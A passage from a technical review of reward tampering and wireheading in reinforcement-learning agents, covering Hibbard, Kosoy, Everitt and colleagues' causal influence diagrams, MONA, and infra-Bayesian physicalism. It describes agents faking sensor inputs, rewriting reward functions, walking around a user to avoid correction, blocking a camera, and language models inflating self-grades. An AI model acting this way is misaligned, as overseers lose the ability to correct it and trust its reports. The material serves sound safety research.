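Even if the match is right, the model may be wrong. If the robot's model doesn't include the fact that pictures can fool cameras, the robot will hold up the picture and conclude that it has ten diamonds. Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways first. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. Wireheading is therefore a minor worry when an agent's model is poor and won't happen when the model is good.

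This is persuasive for errors that have obvious consequences, but errors about sensors can go unnoticed. A robot that believes its camera always shows the tray will hold up the picture, see the ten diamonds it predicted and become more confident in its model. The agent's preference for short programs can favour such errors. Until the robot has some experience with pictures, models with and without the exception for pictures fit its history equally well. If the exception adds ten bits to the program, the model without it starts out about a thousand times as probable. Planning also favours such errors, because the robot looks for the action with the highest predicted score and so is more likely to choose an action if a mistake makes it look better than it is.

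Hibbard's first agent avoided this trap because it tried the delusion box during training and learned that the hidden cycle continued while the box was on. The diamond robot could learn a similar lesson by holding up a picture, taking it down and finding the tray empty. But it can learn this way only from tampering that it can undo and whose effects it can later discover. The designer would also have to hope that a robot trained on pictures understood what would happen if it spliced the camera's cable.

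### Values that no observation bears on

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies agents that value things they don't directly perceive. For example, someone in Dominica may donate money to save a life in Africa and never see the result. One natural way to model this is to assign a reward to each hidden state, much as Hibbard does. Kosoy shows that an agent in such a model may be unable to learn what to do, however much experience it has, even if none of its mistakes are permanent.

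In her example, two states look identical but have different rewards. The agent doesn't know which of its two actions leads to the better state, and it can't find out from its observations. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the two possibilities are equally likely, the agent expects 0.5 per turn forever. An agent that knew which action was better would earn 1 per turn, and this difference, called regret, never shrinks.

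Replacing the hidden reward with the agent's own expectation of it doesn't fix this. It leaves the agent's expected total unchanged, so the agent chooses the same actions. The only change is that the regret disappears from the calculation, because each action now counts as worth 0.5 even for an agent that knows the truth.

Kosoy instead requires that rewards depend only on differences that observation could reveal. An "instrumental state" specifies the probabilities of everything the agent might observe, for every course of action it could take. Two situations with the same probabilities for every course of action are the same instrumental state. With one turn left, two possible actions and two possible observations, an instrumental state consists of two numbers, the probabilities of the first observation under each action. For longer periods, it also specifies which state follows each combination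 of action and observation.

An instrumental reward function assigns a number to each of these states. It must be continuous, and a state equivalent to a coin toss between two others must be worth their average. Kosoy proves that these are exactly the reward functions that some experiment can estimate. For each one, there is an experiment that is certain to end, and a way of scoring its results so that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began.

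These experiments can interfere with the agent's goal. In an example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an agent tries to make paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn what the levers do, but otherwise keep it closed. This is nearly the opposite of using a delusion box, because the agent gives up seeing paperclips so that more of them get made.

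Kosoy's learning guarantee covers a simpler case, in which the agent can see which state it is in but doesn't know what the state is worth. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but has to run an experiment to learn which metal is heavier. The algorithm picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts on it for a while. It then runs the experiment that estimates the reward, updates its beliefs and picks again. As the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average regret per turn tends to zero. The theorem assumes that the experiments have a bounded average length and that the agent can recover from any mistake. Kosoy left the case of hidden states for later work.

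The restriction to instrumental states also excludes some reasonable goals. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save someone only by blocking a bullet that will destroy the robot. If its observations after its destruction are always the same blank signal, then all the outcomes that follow are the same instrumental state and have the same reward. The robot therefore can't prefer the outcome in which the person survives. Kosoy notes that rewards outside the agent's possible experience would solve this, but the learning guarantee would no longer hold.

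Whether an instrumental reward prevents tampering depends on the experiment that defines it. The picture of ten diamonds earns the full reward if the experiment is to look through the camera, but nothing if the experiment is to clear away anything in front of the camera and then look. If the robot could permanently alter its sensors so that every experiment it could ever run gave the same results as if there were ten real diamonds, it would be in the same instrumental state as if it had the diamonds. It would therefore have to get the same reward. Hibbard's utility can differ between the two cases, because the robot's history includes the change to its sensors.

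Kosoy also defines "semi-instrumental" rewards, which can depend on the agent's history as well as the current state, so they could penalise the alteration too. But this flexibility has the same drawback as Dewey's proposal, because any policy, including one that wireheads, is optimal under some semi-instrumental reward.

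## Causal analyses of reward tampering

Hibbard worked out by hand that his agents had no reason to fool themselves in two small worlds. A more general method is to map what affects what, then look for ways an agent's actions could change its score. Everitt and colleagues use such maps, called causal influence diagrams, to analyse the main kinds of tampering and the designs proposed against them.

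### How to read a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Some variables are the agent's decisions, some are utilities, and the rest describe the world. The agent tries to maximise the expected total of the utilities. An arrow normally means that one variable can affect another. An arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it decides.

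Suppose the diamond robot's score is the number of diamonds in its camera image, divided by ten. The diagram's four variables are the robot's decision, the tray, the image and the score. The decision has an arrow to the tray, because the robot can make diamonds, and another to the image, because the robot can hold a picture up to the camera. There are also arrows from the tray to the image and from the image to the score.

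An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event, as Everitt and colleagues use the term, if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. A variable can therefore be the object of an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility, meaning a route that follows the arrows forwards all the way. The image lies on such a path:

decision → image → score

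*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive" using a hypothetical change to one variable, X. The change gives X the value it would have had under some other decision, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, a change of this kind would alter the expected utility.

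The robot's best decision is to hold up the picture, which scores 1.0. If we swap the image for the one the robot would have seen by working, the score falls to 0.6, so the robot has an incentive to control the image. If we instead change only the tray, giving it the six diamonds that work would have produced, the picture still covers the camera and the score stays at 1.0. So the robot has no incentive to control the tray, although the tray also lies on a causal path to the score.

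*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. "Compatible" means that some choice of numbers for the arrows would produce the incentive. The absence of a path therefore rules out the incentive, but when there is a path, we have to check the numbers to know whether the incentive exists.

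The path has to start at a decision because agents can't control everything they would like to. An earlier criterion found an incentive on any variable that the agent would benefit from controlling if it could. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) objects that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so.

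If every path from a variable, such as an observation, to a utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might clean its camera lens to find out which of two furnaces works.

### Tampering with the reward function

The running example in Everitt and colleagues' paper is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. Its intended task is to bring diamonds, and no rocks, to a goal area. In one version the agent can change its own reward function, and on each turn it receives

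reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

where a and b are each either +1 or −1. The intended setting is a = +1 and b = −1, but the agent starts with the two the wrong way round, so it gets rewarded for rocks. If it walks over a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles switch a and b when the agent stands on them.

With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 0 under both the initial and the intended settings, but 2 if a and b are both +1. An optimal standard reinforcement learner therefore sets a and b to +1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds.

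In the diagram, each turn has a state, a reward function, an action and a reward. The designer wants the agent to earn reward along this path:

first action → next state → reward

But the agent's action can also affect the reward function, which adds another:

first action → next reward function → reward

The usual remedy is to remove the last arrow in the causal diagram. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed that an agent should judge its predicted future by the reward function it has now. A standard agent scores each future state with the reward function in place at that turn and adds up the results, whereas this agent scores all of those states with today's function. Switching a and b no longer raises the total, because the agent doesn't evaluate its plan with the new settings.

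Another route remains, because a new reward function would change what the agent does later:

first action → next reward function → second action → later state → reward

The current reward function assigns the reward at the end of this path. An agent that takes the path into account has a reason to keep its function unchanged, so that its later actions still serve its present aim. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to reverse earlier plans when the objective changes. In the grid, it gathers rocks and avoids the two switches, which could give it an easier goal, and the user, who could correct the goal it has.

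A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if its current reward function would govern all its future decisions, even though this is false. This assumption removes the arrow from the next reward function to the second action, so the agent has no reason to protect its reward function. In the grid, this agent doesn't walk around the user, so the user corrects it on the way and it gathers diamonds as intended.

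That success depends on where the user is standing. An agent with no reason to influence its reward function has no reason to seek a correction either, so it would go on gathering rocks if the user stood in a far corner. It also won't protect a good reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the function or to let the user change it. They suggest that some common learning algorithms may already behave like one of these versions, with Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm, naturally TI-considering.

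The TI-ignoring result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that reward depends on the state of the world, not on what the reward function has become. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will behave. These assumptions can fail. If other agents can read its reward function, an agent may want to rewrite that function to persuade them that it will cooperate. A TI-considering agent might also change its reward function to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

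### Tampering with the feedback

An agent that walks around the user is tampering with feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a form of reward-function tampering because it also leaves the agent with a reward function that its designers didn't intend. The TI-considering agent has a reason to tamper with feedback, and the TI-ignoring agent avoids doing so only by ignoring future corrections. An agent that plans for corrections without trying to influence their content would be better than either.

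One way to build it is to make the reward depend on the intended reward function, which the agent can neither see nor alter. What the user says or does is then only evidence about that function. The agent can still affect this evidence, but the path from the evidence to the reward goes through the agent's own decisions:

first action → user's feedback → second action → later state → reward

By the rule about informative variables, a "direct learning" agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to learn more from it. In the grid, if the agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

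The difficulty is specifying how feedback relates to the intended reward function. The agent never observes this function or the rewards it assigns, so it can't learn the relation from experience and the designer has to supply it. A designer might assume that users act more or less rationally in pursuit of the task, but that assumption fails for feedback the agent has already corrupted. If the designer gets the relation wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. An incentive to learn can also be dangerous in itself, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user.

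The "counterfactual" design avoids having to specify the relation. The designer chooses a fixed safe policy that the agent does not optimise, and the agent maximises the reward function it predicts it would have had if it had followed that policy. The diagram contains an actual and a hypothetical copy of history. The reward function from the hypothetical copy scores the states in the actual copy, and no arrow leads from the agent's real actions to the hypothetical copy. Suppose the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds.

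This works only if users in the hypothetical history would follow the same stable rules that the agent learned from their responses in the actual one. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy, such as an objection to something that only the real agent did. Both designs can require a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about its learning process, so that if the process goes badly, the user can replace it with one that outputs the current reward function.

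### Tampering with the inputs

For input tampering, Everitt and colleagues change the grid so that the agent sees only four tiles at a time. Its reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in its latest view of the goal area. One special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay fixed in its view as it moves. If the agent tries to add a fifth, they all disappear. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

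The diagram now includes a variable for how the agent's observations relate to the world, and the agent's action can affect it:

first action → relation between world and observation → observation → reward

The agent also has some incentive not to fake its observations, because it uses them to decide what to do and fakes make them less useful. That incentive disappears if the agent and the reward program have separate cameras, because the agent can then block the program's camera without affecting its own.

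One solution, from Dewey, bases the reward on the agent's whole history. If some policy reliably completes the task, the designer can reward the agent only for following it. In the grid, the agent would be rewarded for stepping up, stepping right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right steps could program them directly. A history-based reward function also can't prevent its own replacement, because the old function no longer determines the agent's reward once a new one is in place.

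The other solution, Hibbard's, computes reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Everitt and colleagues use diagrams to study a problem this creates. An agent's beliefs are numbers inside a predictive model, and the reward program has to interpret those numbers correctly. Suppose one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). Unless the program is updated to match, it will reward the opposite behaviour. That gives a TI-considering agent a reason to prevent changes to its predictive model, including improvements. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current model would guide all its later actions, so its diagram has no path through future models to create this incentive.

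But the path through the observations remains. In the diagram that combines their designs, the agent's action can still affect how observations relate to the world, observations still affect beliefs, and beliefs still determine reward. The graphical test therefore doesn't rule out input tampering here. As in Hibbard's two worlds, the agent is protected because it doesn't mistake observations it has faked for evidence. In the grid, the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it, so a model trained to predict observations predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamonds.

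Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward program can accurately read from the agent's beliefs whether the task is done. Otherwise the agent may seek out beliefs that the program misreads. Getting a system to reveal what it knows is itself a research problem, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises with causal influence diagrams.

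The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. A reward function can encourage the agent to find out by giving reward only when success is clear. Suppose the diamond robot scores 1 if it is at least 95% sure that the diamonds are there and 0 otherwise. If it is 90% sure, it scores 0 if it doesn't look and can expect 0.9 from a conclusive look. Under Hibbard's averaged utility, looking would have no value in itself.

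### Wirehead-vulnerable agents

Majha and colleagues draw similar diagrams for AIXI. They begin with an agent that can affect only the state of the world, then add six parts that it might tamper with: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the agent's belief, and the procedure that updates the belief. If the environment supplies the reward directly, no arrow leads from observation to reward, so the agent has no reason to tamper with its observations. It does have a reason if the reward depends on them. If the reward depends on beliefs, the agent may have a reason to tamper with those too.

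Majha and colleagues are unsure whether perfect Bayesian updating would prevent an agent from tampering with its own beliefs. A cleaning robot that stores its beliefs in memory might find the right address and overwrite its belief about the room with the belief that the room is clean. An agent that evaluates this plan with its current predictive model, as Everitt and colleagues propose, should predict that the room will still be dirty.

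Majha and colleagues define a wirehead-vulnerable agent by comparing its policies with those of a "dualistic" (Cartesian) agent, which can affect only the state of the world. Any other agent is partially embedded. A partially embedded agent is wirehead-vulnerable if its set of policies differs from the dualistic agent's in every "non-simple" environment, meaning one in which neither set includes every possible policy. It is strongly wirehead-vulnerable if the two sets have no policy in common. Majha and colleagues don't yet know how to tell the two kinds of vulnerable agent apart reliably. They also concede that their definition may classify an agent that corrects its designer's mistake as wirehead-vulnerable, because the definition doesn't refer to what the designer wanted.

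Majha and colleagues ran their experiments in a simulator with a computable approximation of AIXI. The agent searches a grid, between 7 and 20 tiles wide, for a tile that dispenses reward. The simulator already had a blue tile that sets the reward signal to the maximum, and they added versions that tamper with the reward function, the observation and the observation function. The agent wireheaded in all four versions. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently when the planner looked far enough ahead.

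These results confirm the diagrams' predictions in a case where the predictions were unlikely to fail. The planner maximises reward by design, and in the reward-signal version the blue tile gave a reward of about 10¹⁶ per turn, far more than the agent could get without tampering. The experiments didn't test tampering with beliefs, where the theory is least certain.

### What a missing path leaves open

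If a diagram has no path from the agent's decision through a variable to its score, the agent has no reason to control that variable as a means to its score, but it may still alter it as a side effect. For example, a robot might melt down its camera to make more diamonds without trying to affect what the camera shows. The definition in *Agent Incentives* deliberately excludes such side effects.

The diagram can also be wrong. If the designer overlooks an arrow, the test may miss an agent's incentive to control a variable. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives a rule for building part of the diagram. Starting from a causal graph, it adds a utility for each variable that contributes value of its own, with arrows to the utility from that variable and its direct effects. This leaves less to the designer's judgement, but someone still has to get the causal graph right. Everitt and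 colleagues also acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their criteria can't compare the strength of two incentives. Their proofs cover a single decision, although choosing a whole policy at the start can count as one.

Later work refines the criterion. *Agent Incentives* identifies variables an agent has a reason to control. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention by the specific outcomes that give an agent its reasons for choosing a policy. For settings with several agents, *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) classifies the ways a designer can intervene and uses the classification to modify incentives.

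*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) tested a form of current-reward-function optimisation on standard learning algorithms. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program trains two copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without it. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and future value, and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

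One of the seven tasks is a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Each turn, the agent earns 1 for every diamond in the goal area and loses 1 for every rock, but a switch makes the observed reward for a rock +10. The agents first trained in a grid without the switch. In the full grid, an ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the protected agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The overall result was the same in the other six tasks.

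In another task, the agent waters tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. Here the method worked only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. This fits the diagrams, since judging plans by the current reward function removes the path through the function but not the one through the observations.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the early training. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after early training and didn't screen experiences, the agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed where the frozen model contained errors. They also warn that a poorly calibrated starting point can entrench bad preferences. The TI-considering agent has the same problem, but their grid doesn't test it, because the agent starts with the right reward function and never needs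 a correction.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train an agent to maximise only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful its action will be later. They prove with a causal influence diagram that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. In one test, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. There are two boxes, so the agent can score twice by using one to block the camera. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but the agent trained to look only one step ahead did not.

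The overseer's estimates in this test came from a policy that already did the task properly, and real overseers will know less. The agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action. Farquhar and colleagues add that their method removes the incentive that training creates but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't tamper, because it may have acquired other aims in some other way.

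Some evidence from language models suggests the same caution. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models to grade their own answers. When the grades determined the reward, the models inflated them without becoming correspondingly more accurate, especially when summarising text. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the models inflated them less but could still be significantly overconfident.

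### A diagram for a loss over computations

We can draw the same kind of diagram for infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy and Appel don't present their theory this way, so the diagram is an interpretation. The agent's action affects the physical world. The physical world determines which computations are realized, meaning those whose outputs its state depends on, and the realized computations determine the loss:

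action → physical world → realized computations → loss

The physical world also determines what the agent observes. The observation has an arrow to the agent's next decision and none to the loss:

physical world → observation → next action

Any path from an observation to the loss therefore passes through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence an observation is to learn more from it. The diamond robot would learn less if it held a picture in front of its camera. A loss over computations thus appears to address input tampering.

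This reading assumes that the valued computations don't include the agent's own processing of what it sees. If they did, observations could also affect the loss through that processing. The path through the physical world also includes the robot's own computer, so the diagram alone doesn't distinguish making diamonds from simulating them. And the agent has only beliefs about which computations are realized, so a mistaken belief could still lead it to hold up the picture.

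The other two problems remain. The diagram has no variable for the loss function because the theory treats it as fixed, but a real machine would have to store it. If the agent's actions can alter the stored function, the designer has to decide whether the agent should judge its plans by the current version, and whether it should resist correction. If people train the loss function by giving feedback, the agent may also be able to influence them, and defining the loss over computations doesn't prevent this.

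## How infra-Bayesian physicalism determines which computations a world runs

The diagram for IBP has an arrow from the physical world to the realized computations, and much of the theory's mathematics defines that arrow. It is fairly clear what it means for a laptop to run an installed program, but much less clear what it means for a universe of quantum fields to run one. Roughly, Kosoy and Appel say that a universe runs a program if the universe would look different had the program's output been different. To make this precise, they need a way to describe the outputs a program might have had, and a kind of belief that allows for those alternatives.

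### Computational universes and physical states

A computational universe assigns an output to every program on a given list, where each program returns one output from a fixed set. Γ (gamma) is the set of all computational universes. If the list has three programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has 2³ = 8 members. Only one is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. For example, if one program checks whether a certain eleven-digit number is prime, the agent has to consider both answers until it runs the program or finds a proof.

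Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Γ assigns them one anyway, which is harmless because no physical event could contradict the assigned output.

Φ (phi) is a set of physical states, each describing the whole history of a universe. Every hypothesis can have its own Φ, so one may describe the world as atoms and another as quantum fields. Γ is the same for every hypothesis, so a loss that depends only on programs and their outputs needs no translation when the agent adopts a different theory of physics.

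A hypothesis, written Θ, is a joint belief about Γ and Φ. Suppose a computer runs a program and shows the output on its screen. The agent knows neither the output nor what is on the screen, but it knows that the two match. In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan on episode 14 of the podcast *AXRP*, Kosoy called this link "entanglement" and said that the agent uses it to work out which computations are running. The designer doesn't have to list these links in advance, because the agent starts with a wide range of hypotheses, favouring simple ones, and narrows them down using evidence.

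### Beliefs judged by their worst case

An ordinary Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with a single probability distribution. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of distributions and does not consider any of them more likely than another. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent evaluates each plan by its highest expected loss across the distributions in the set.

The motivation is that an agent inside the world is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete description of it, so all its precise hypotheses may be false. Kosoy and Filan discuss an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a simple pattern, and those on odd days follow no pattern the agent has considered. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses, but if they aren't, its mistakes about them can stop it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian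 agent can have a hypothesis that specifies the even bits and leaves the odd ones open.

Kosoy and Appel also allow the probabilities to sum to less than 1. They call such an assignment a contribution, but "weighting" is easier to remember. A weighting θ (small theta) gives each possibility a weight of 0 or more, and the weights sum to at most 1. A belief is a set of weightings that meets three conditions:

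- It contains every average of its members.
- It contains the limit of any sequence of its members.
- If it contains a weighting, it also contains every weighting obtained by reducing some of the weights.

A hypothesis must also contain at least one weighting that sums to exactly 1. The agent's expected loss for a loss function L is then

Θ(L) = the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of the sum of weight × loss.

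The smaller weightings never raise this maximum when losses are 0 or more. They are included because the agent will need to delete weight from some possibilities without scaling up the rest.

For example, suppose an agent has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and its loss would be 0.2 if the output is 0 and 0.6 if it is 1. Its belief includes the weighting that puts all the weight on 1, so its expected loss is 0.6. A Bayesian agent that considered the two outputs equally likely would have an expected loss of 0.4.

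### What the physical world settles about programs

α (alpha) is the set of all computational universes that nobody could tell apart by examining the physical world, however closely they looked. A program is realized if every universe in α gives it the same output.

Suppose two programs, P and Q, each output 0 or 1. We can write a computational universe as two digits, with P's output first.

| α | What the physical world settles |
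|---|---|
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing about either program |
| {00, 01} | P outputs 0 |
| {00, 11} | P and Q have the same output |
| {00} | P and Q both output 0 |

P is realized in the second row, and both programs are realized in the fourth. In the third row, neither program is realized on its own, but the fact that their outputs match is. Kosoy and Appel therefore prefer to say which facts about computations are physically manifest, and treat a list of running programs as a simplification. A larger α means fewer facts are manifest.

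*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), by Marcus Ogren, illustrates how hard it is for a program to be unrealized. Suppose α contains one computational universe in which 7 × 9 is 16 and another in which it is 42. Then nothing in physical history can depend on the product, so nobody has ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or arranged 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

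### The bridge transform

The agent starts with beliefs about Γ and Φ, and needs beliefs about α as well. The bridge transform, written Br, supplies them. It takes a hypothesis Θ and returns a set of weightings over triples (y, α, x), where y is a computational universe, α is the set just described and x is a physical state. Definition 1.1 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* specifies which weightings belong to this set. A weighting θ is in Br(Θ) if and only if

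1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ

In the first condition, supp θ is the set of triples with positive weight, and elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y belongs to α. The condition therefore requires the actual computational universe to always be among those compatible with the physical world.

The second condition is a test with several steps, which the symbols list from right to left:

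- Choose any rule s that replaces each computational universe with a computational universe, possibly the same one.
- Apply the rule to y in every triple and leave α and x unchanged. This is (s × id)∗.
- Delete the weight of any triple whose new y is not in its α. This is χ.
- Ignore α, and add up the weights of triples that have the same y and x. This is pr.
- Check whether the result is one of the weightings in Θ.

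A candidate has to pass this test for every possible rule. The idea is that if two computational universes really are indistinguishable given the physical world, swapping one for the other can't produce a combination that the hypothesis excludes.

In a simple example, a program outputs 0 or 1, and a screen always shows its output. The hypothesis allows output 0 with "0" on the screen and output 1 with "1" on the screen. To test whether the program could be unrealized, we check the triple in which the output is 0, α is {0, 1} and the screen shows "0". A rule that changes 0 to 1 gives output 1 with "0" on the screen, which the hypothesis excludes, so the triple fails. If α is {0} instead, the same rule produces a y outside α. Its weight is deleted, leaving an empty weighting, which Θ always contains. This triple passes, so the program is realized.

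If the screen is blank whatever the output is, the triple with α = {0, 1} also passes, because changing the output still gives a combination that the hypothesis allows.

Kosoy and Appel say that this definition is justified mostly by its good mathematical properties. They don't derive it from an independent account of what it means to run a program. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I*, the first appendix of proofs to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, restates the second condition in a form that is easier to calculate with. For every rule s and every function g from pairs (y, x) to numbers between 0 and 1, the expected value of g after the changes and deletions must be at most Θ(g).

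### Why one probability distribution is not enough

The blank screen example also shows why the theory needs sets of weightings. Suppose the agent is a Bayesian who gives each output a probability of 0.5. Nothing physical depends on the program, so it shouldn't count as realized.

Let u be the weight that a candidate puts on triples in which the program is unrealized. Let r₀ and r₁ be the weights on triples in which it is realized with outputs 0 and 1. A rule that changes every output to 0 deletes r₁ and leaves u + r₀ on output 0. This can't exceed 0.5, because the agent gives output 0 a probability of 0.5. By the same argument, u + r₁ can't exceed 0.5 either. Adding the two inequalities gives

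2u + r₀ + r₁ ≤ 1.

If the candidate's weights sum to 1, so that u + r₀ + r₁ = 1, then u has to be 0. The program can be unrealized only if the weights sum to less than 1. So the agent more or less has to treat the program as running, even though the screen is blank.

With Knightian uncertainty, the belief contains one weighting that puts everything on output 0 and another that puts everything on output 1. The limit in both inequalities rises from 0.5 to 1, so u can be as high as 1. The agent can meaningfully ask whether a program is running only if it has Knightian uncertainty about the program's output. If the agent already knows that 2 + 2 is 4, the transform always counts that sum as realized.

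### A program that probably runs

Physical evidence about a program is often less clear than a number on a screen. Suppose a lamp is more likely to be on if a program outputs 0 than if it outputs 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output, but knows these probabilities:

| | Lamp on | Lamp off |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
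| The smaller of the two | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is (0.7 + 0.7)/2 = 0.7. Proposition 2.6 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* states that the largest weight the bridge transform allows for "the program is unrealized" is 1 minus this distance, or 0.3.

We can check this by applying the same test to the weight on triples in which the program is unrealized. Under a rule that changes every output to 0, that weight cannot exceed the first row, which is 0.9 with the lamp on and 0.1 with it off. Under a rule that changes every output to 1, it cannot exceed the second row, which is 0.2 with the lamp on and 0.8 with it off. The weight must satisfy both limits, so it cannot exceed the third row, which sums to 0.3.

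If the output is 0, these weights reach that limit: 0.2 on the unrealized triple with the lamp on, 0.1 on the unrealized triple with the lamp off, and 0.7 on the triple in which the program is realized and the lamp is on. They sum to 1, reproduce the first row of the table, and pass the test for every rule.

One machine that behaves like this runs the program with probability 0.7 and, when it does, turns the lamp on if the output is 0. The rest of the time, it ignores the program and turns the lamp on with probability 2/3. The lamp is then on with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9 if the output is 0, and 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 if the output is 1. No machine could produce these probabilities while running the program less often, but one could run it every time and add noise to the result. So the program runs with probability at least 0.7, and the transform gives no upper limit below 1.

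An agent finds itself in the world in the same way. Its program, which Kosoy and Appel call G, takes a history as input and returns an action. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It compares the case in which it would lift its left hand after seeing a red room with the case in which it would lift its right. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe is running G with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. The agent needs only its own source code to do this, not bridge rules.

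### Why any program might be running

The lamp example had a lower limit but no useful upper one, and this is true in general. By Proposition 2.4, if a weighting belongs to the bridge transform, so does any weighting obtained from it by shrinking α while keeping y inside. This property, called downward closure, holds because a smaller α makes the deletion step remove more weight, which leaves a smaller weighting, and Θ contains every weighting smaller than one it already contains. Since a smaller α means more manifest facts, the agent can be sure that a program is running but never that it isn't.

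Kosoy and Appel think this is necessary for agents to refine their physics. An agent may first describe the world in terms of tennis balls, then atoms, and then quantum fields. Each finer description may contain details that depend on further programs. If the agent had concluded from the coarse description that some program wasn't running, the finer one could contradict that conclusion. Downward closure ensures that a more detailed description only narrows the possibilities.

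The drawback is that an agent that assumes the worst case has no way to act on a dislike of the lamp program. Suppose its loss is 0.8 if the program runs and 0.2 if it doesn't. The bridge transform contains a weighting in which the program always runs, so the agent's expected loss is 0.8. Disconnecting the lamp from the program leaves the expected loss at 0.8, because even in a world where nothing visible depends on the program, the agent can't rule out that it is running somewhere unseen.

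If the agent likes the program, the losses are reversed. In the lamp world, the worst case is that the program is unrealized with probability 0.3, which gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. With the lamp disconnected, the worst-case expected loss is 0.8, so this agent has a reason to keep the lamp connected.

Proposition 3.1 generalises the point to any loss function. Replacing the loss in each situation with the highest loss in any situation that has the same program outputs and at least as many manifest facts leaves every expected loss unchanged. A loss function that rises when more computations are realized therefore leads to the same choices as one that doesn't. Kosoy and Appel require that, with the outputs held fixed, realizing more computations never increases the loss. This requirement is the monotonicity principle.

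The principle still lets an agent care about what a program outputs, for example by preferring that a running program output 0 rather than 1. But the agent can't prefer that a program with a given output not run at all. Destroying everything the agent cares about is therefore always the worst outcome, and creating an additional, causally disconnected world can never make things worse, however much suffering it contains.

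Kosoy called this the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory in the interview with Filan. People can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel offered four possible responses in 2021: humans may not be perfect physicalists, the formalism may be wrong, an agent may rank death above the worst outcome because it can never be certain that death is the end, or perhaps we should simply accept the consequences. They considered the first response the most plausible and the last the least plausible.

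### The conservative bridge transform

*Infra-Bayesian physicalism* also mentions an easy workaround, keeping only the weightings in which α is as large as possible. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops this into a second operation, the conservative bridge transform. Ogren calls the original operation the liberal bridge transform and credits Kosoy with all of the mathematics.

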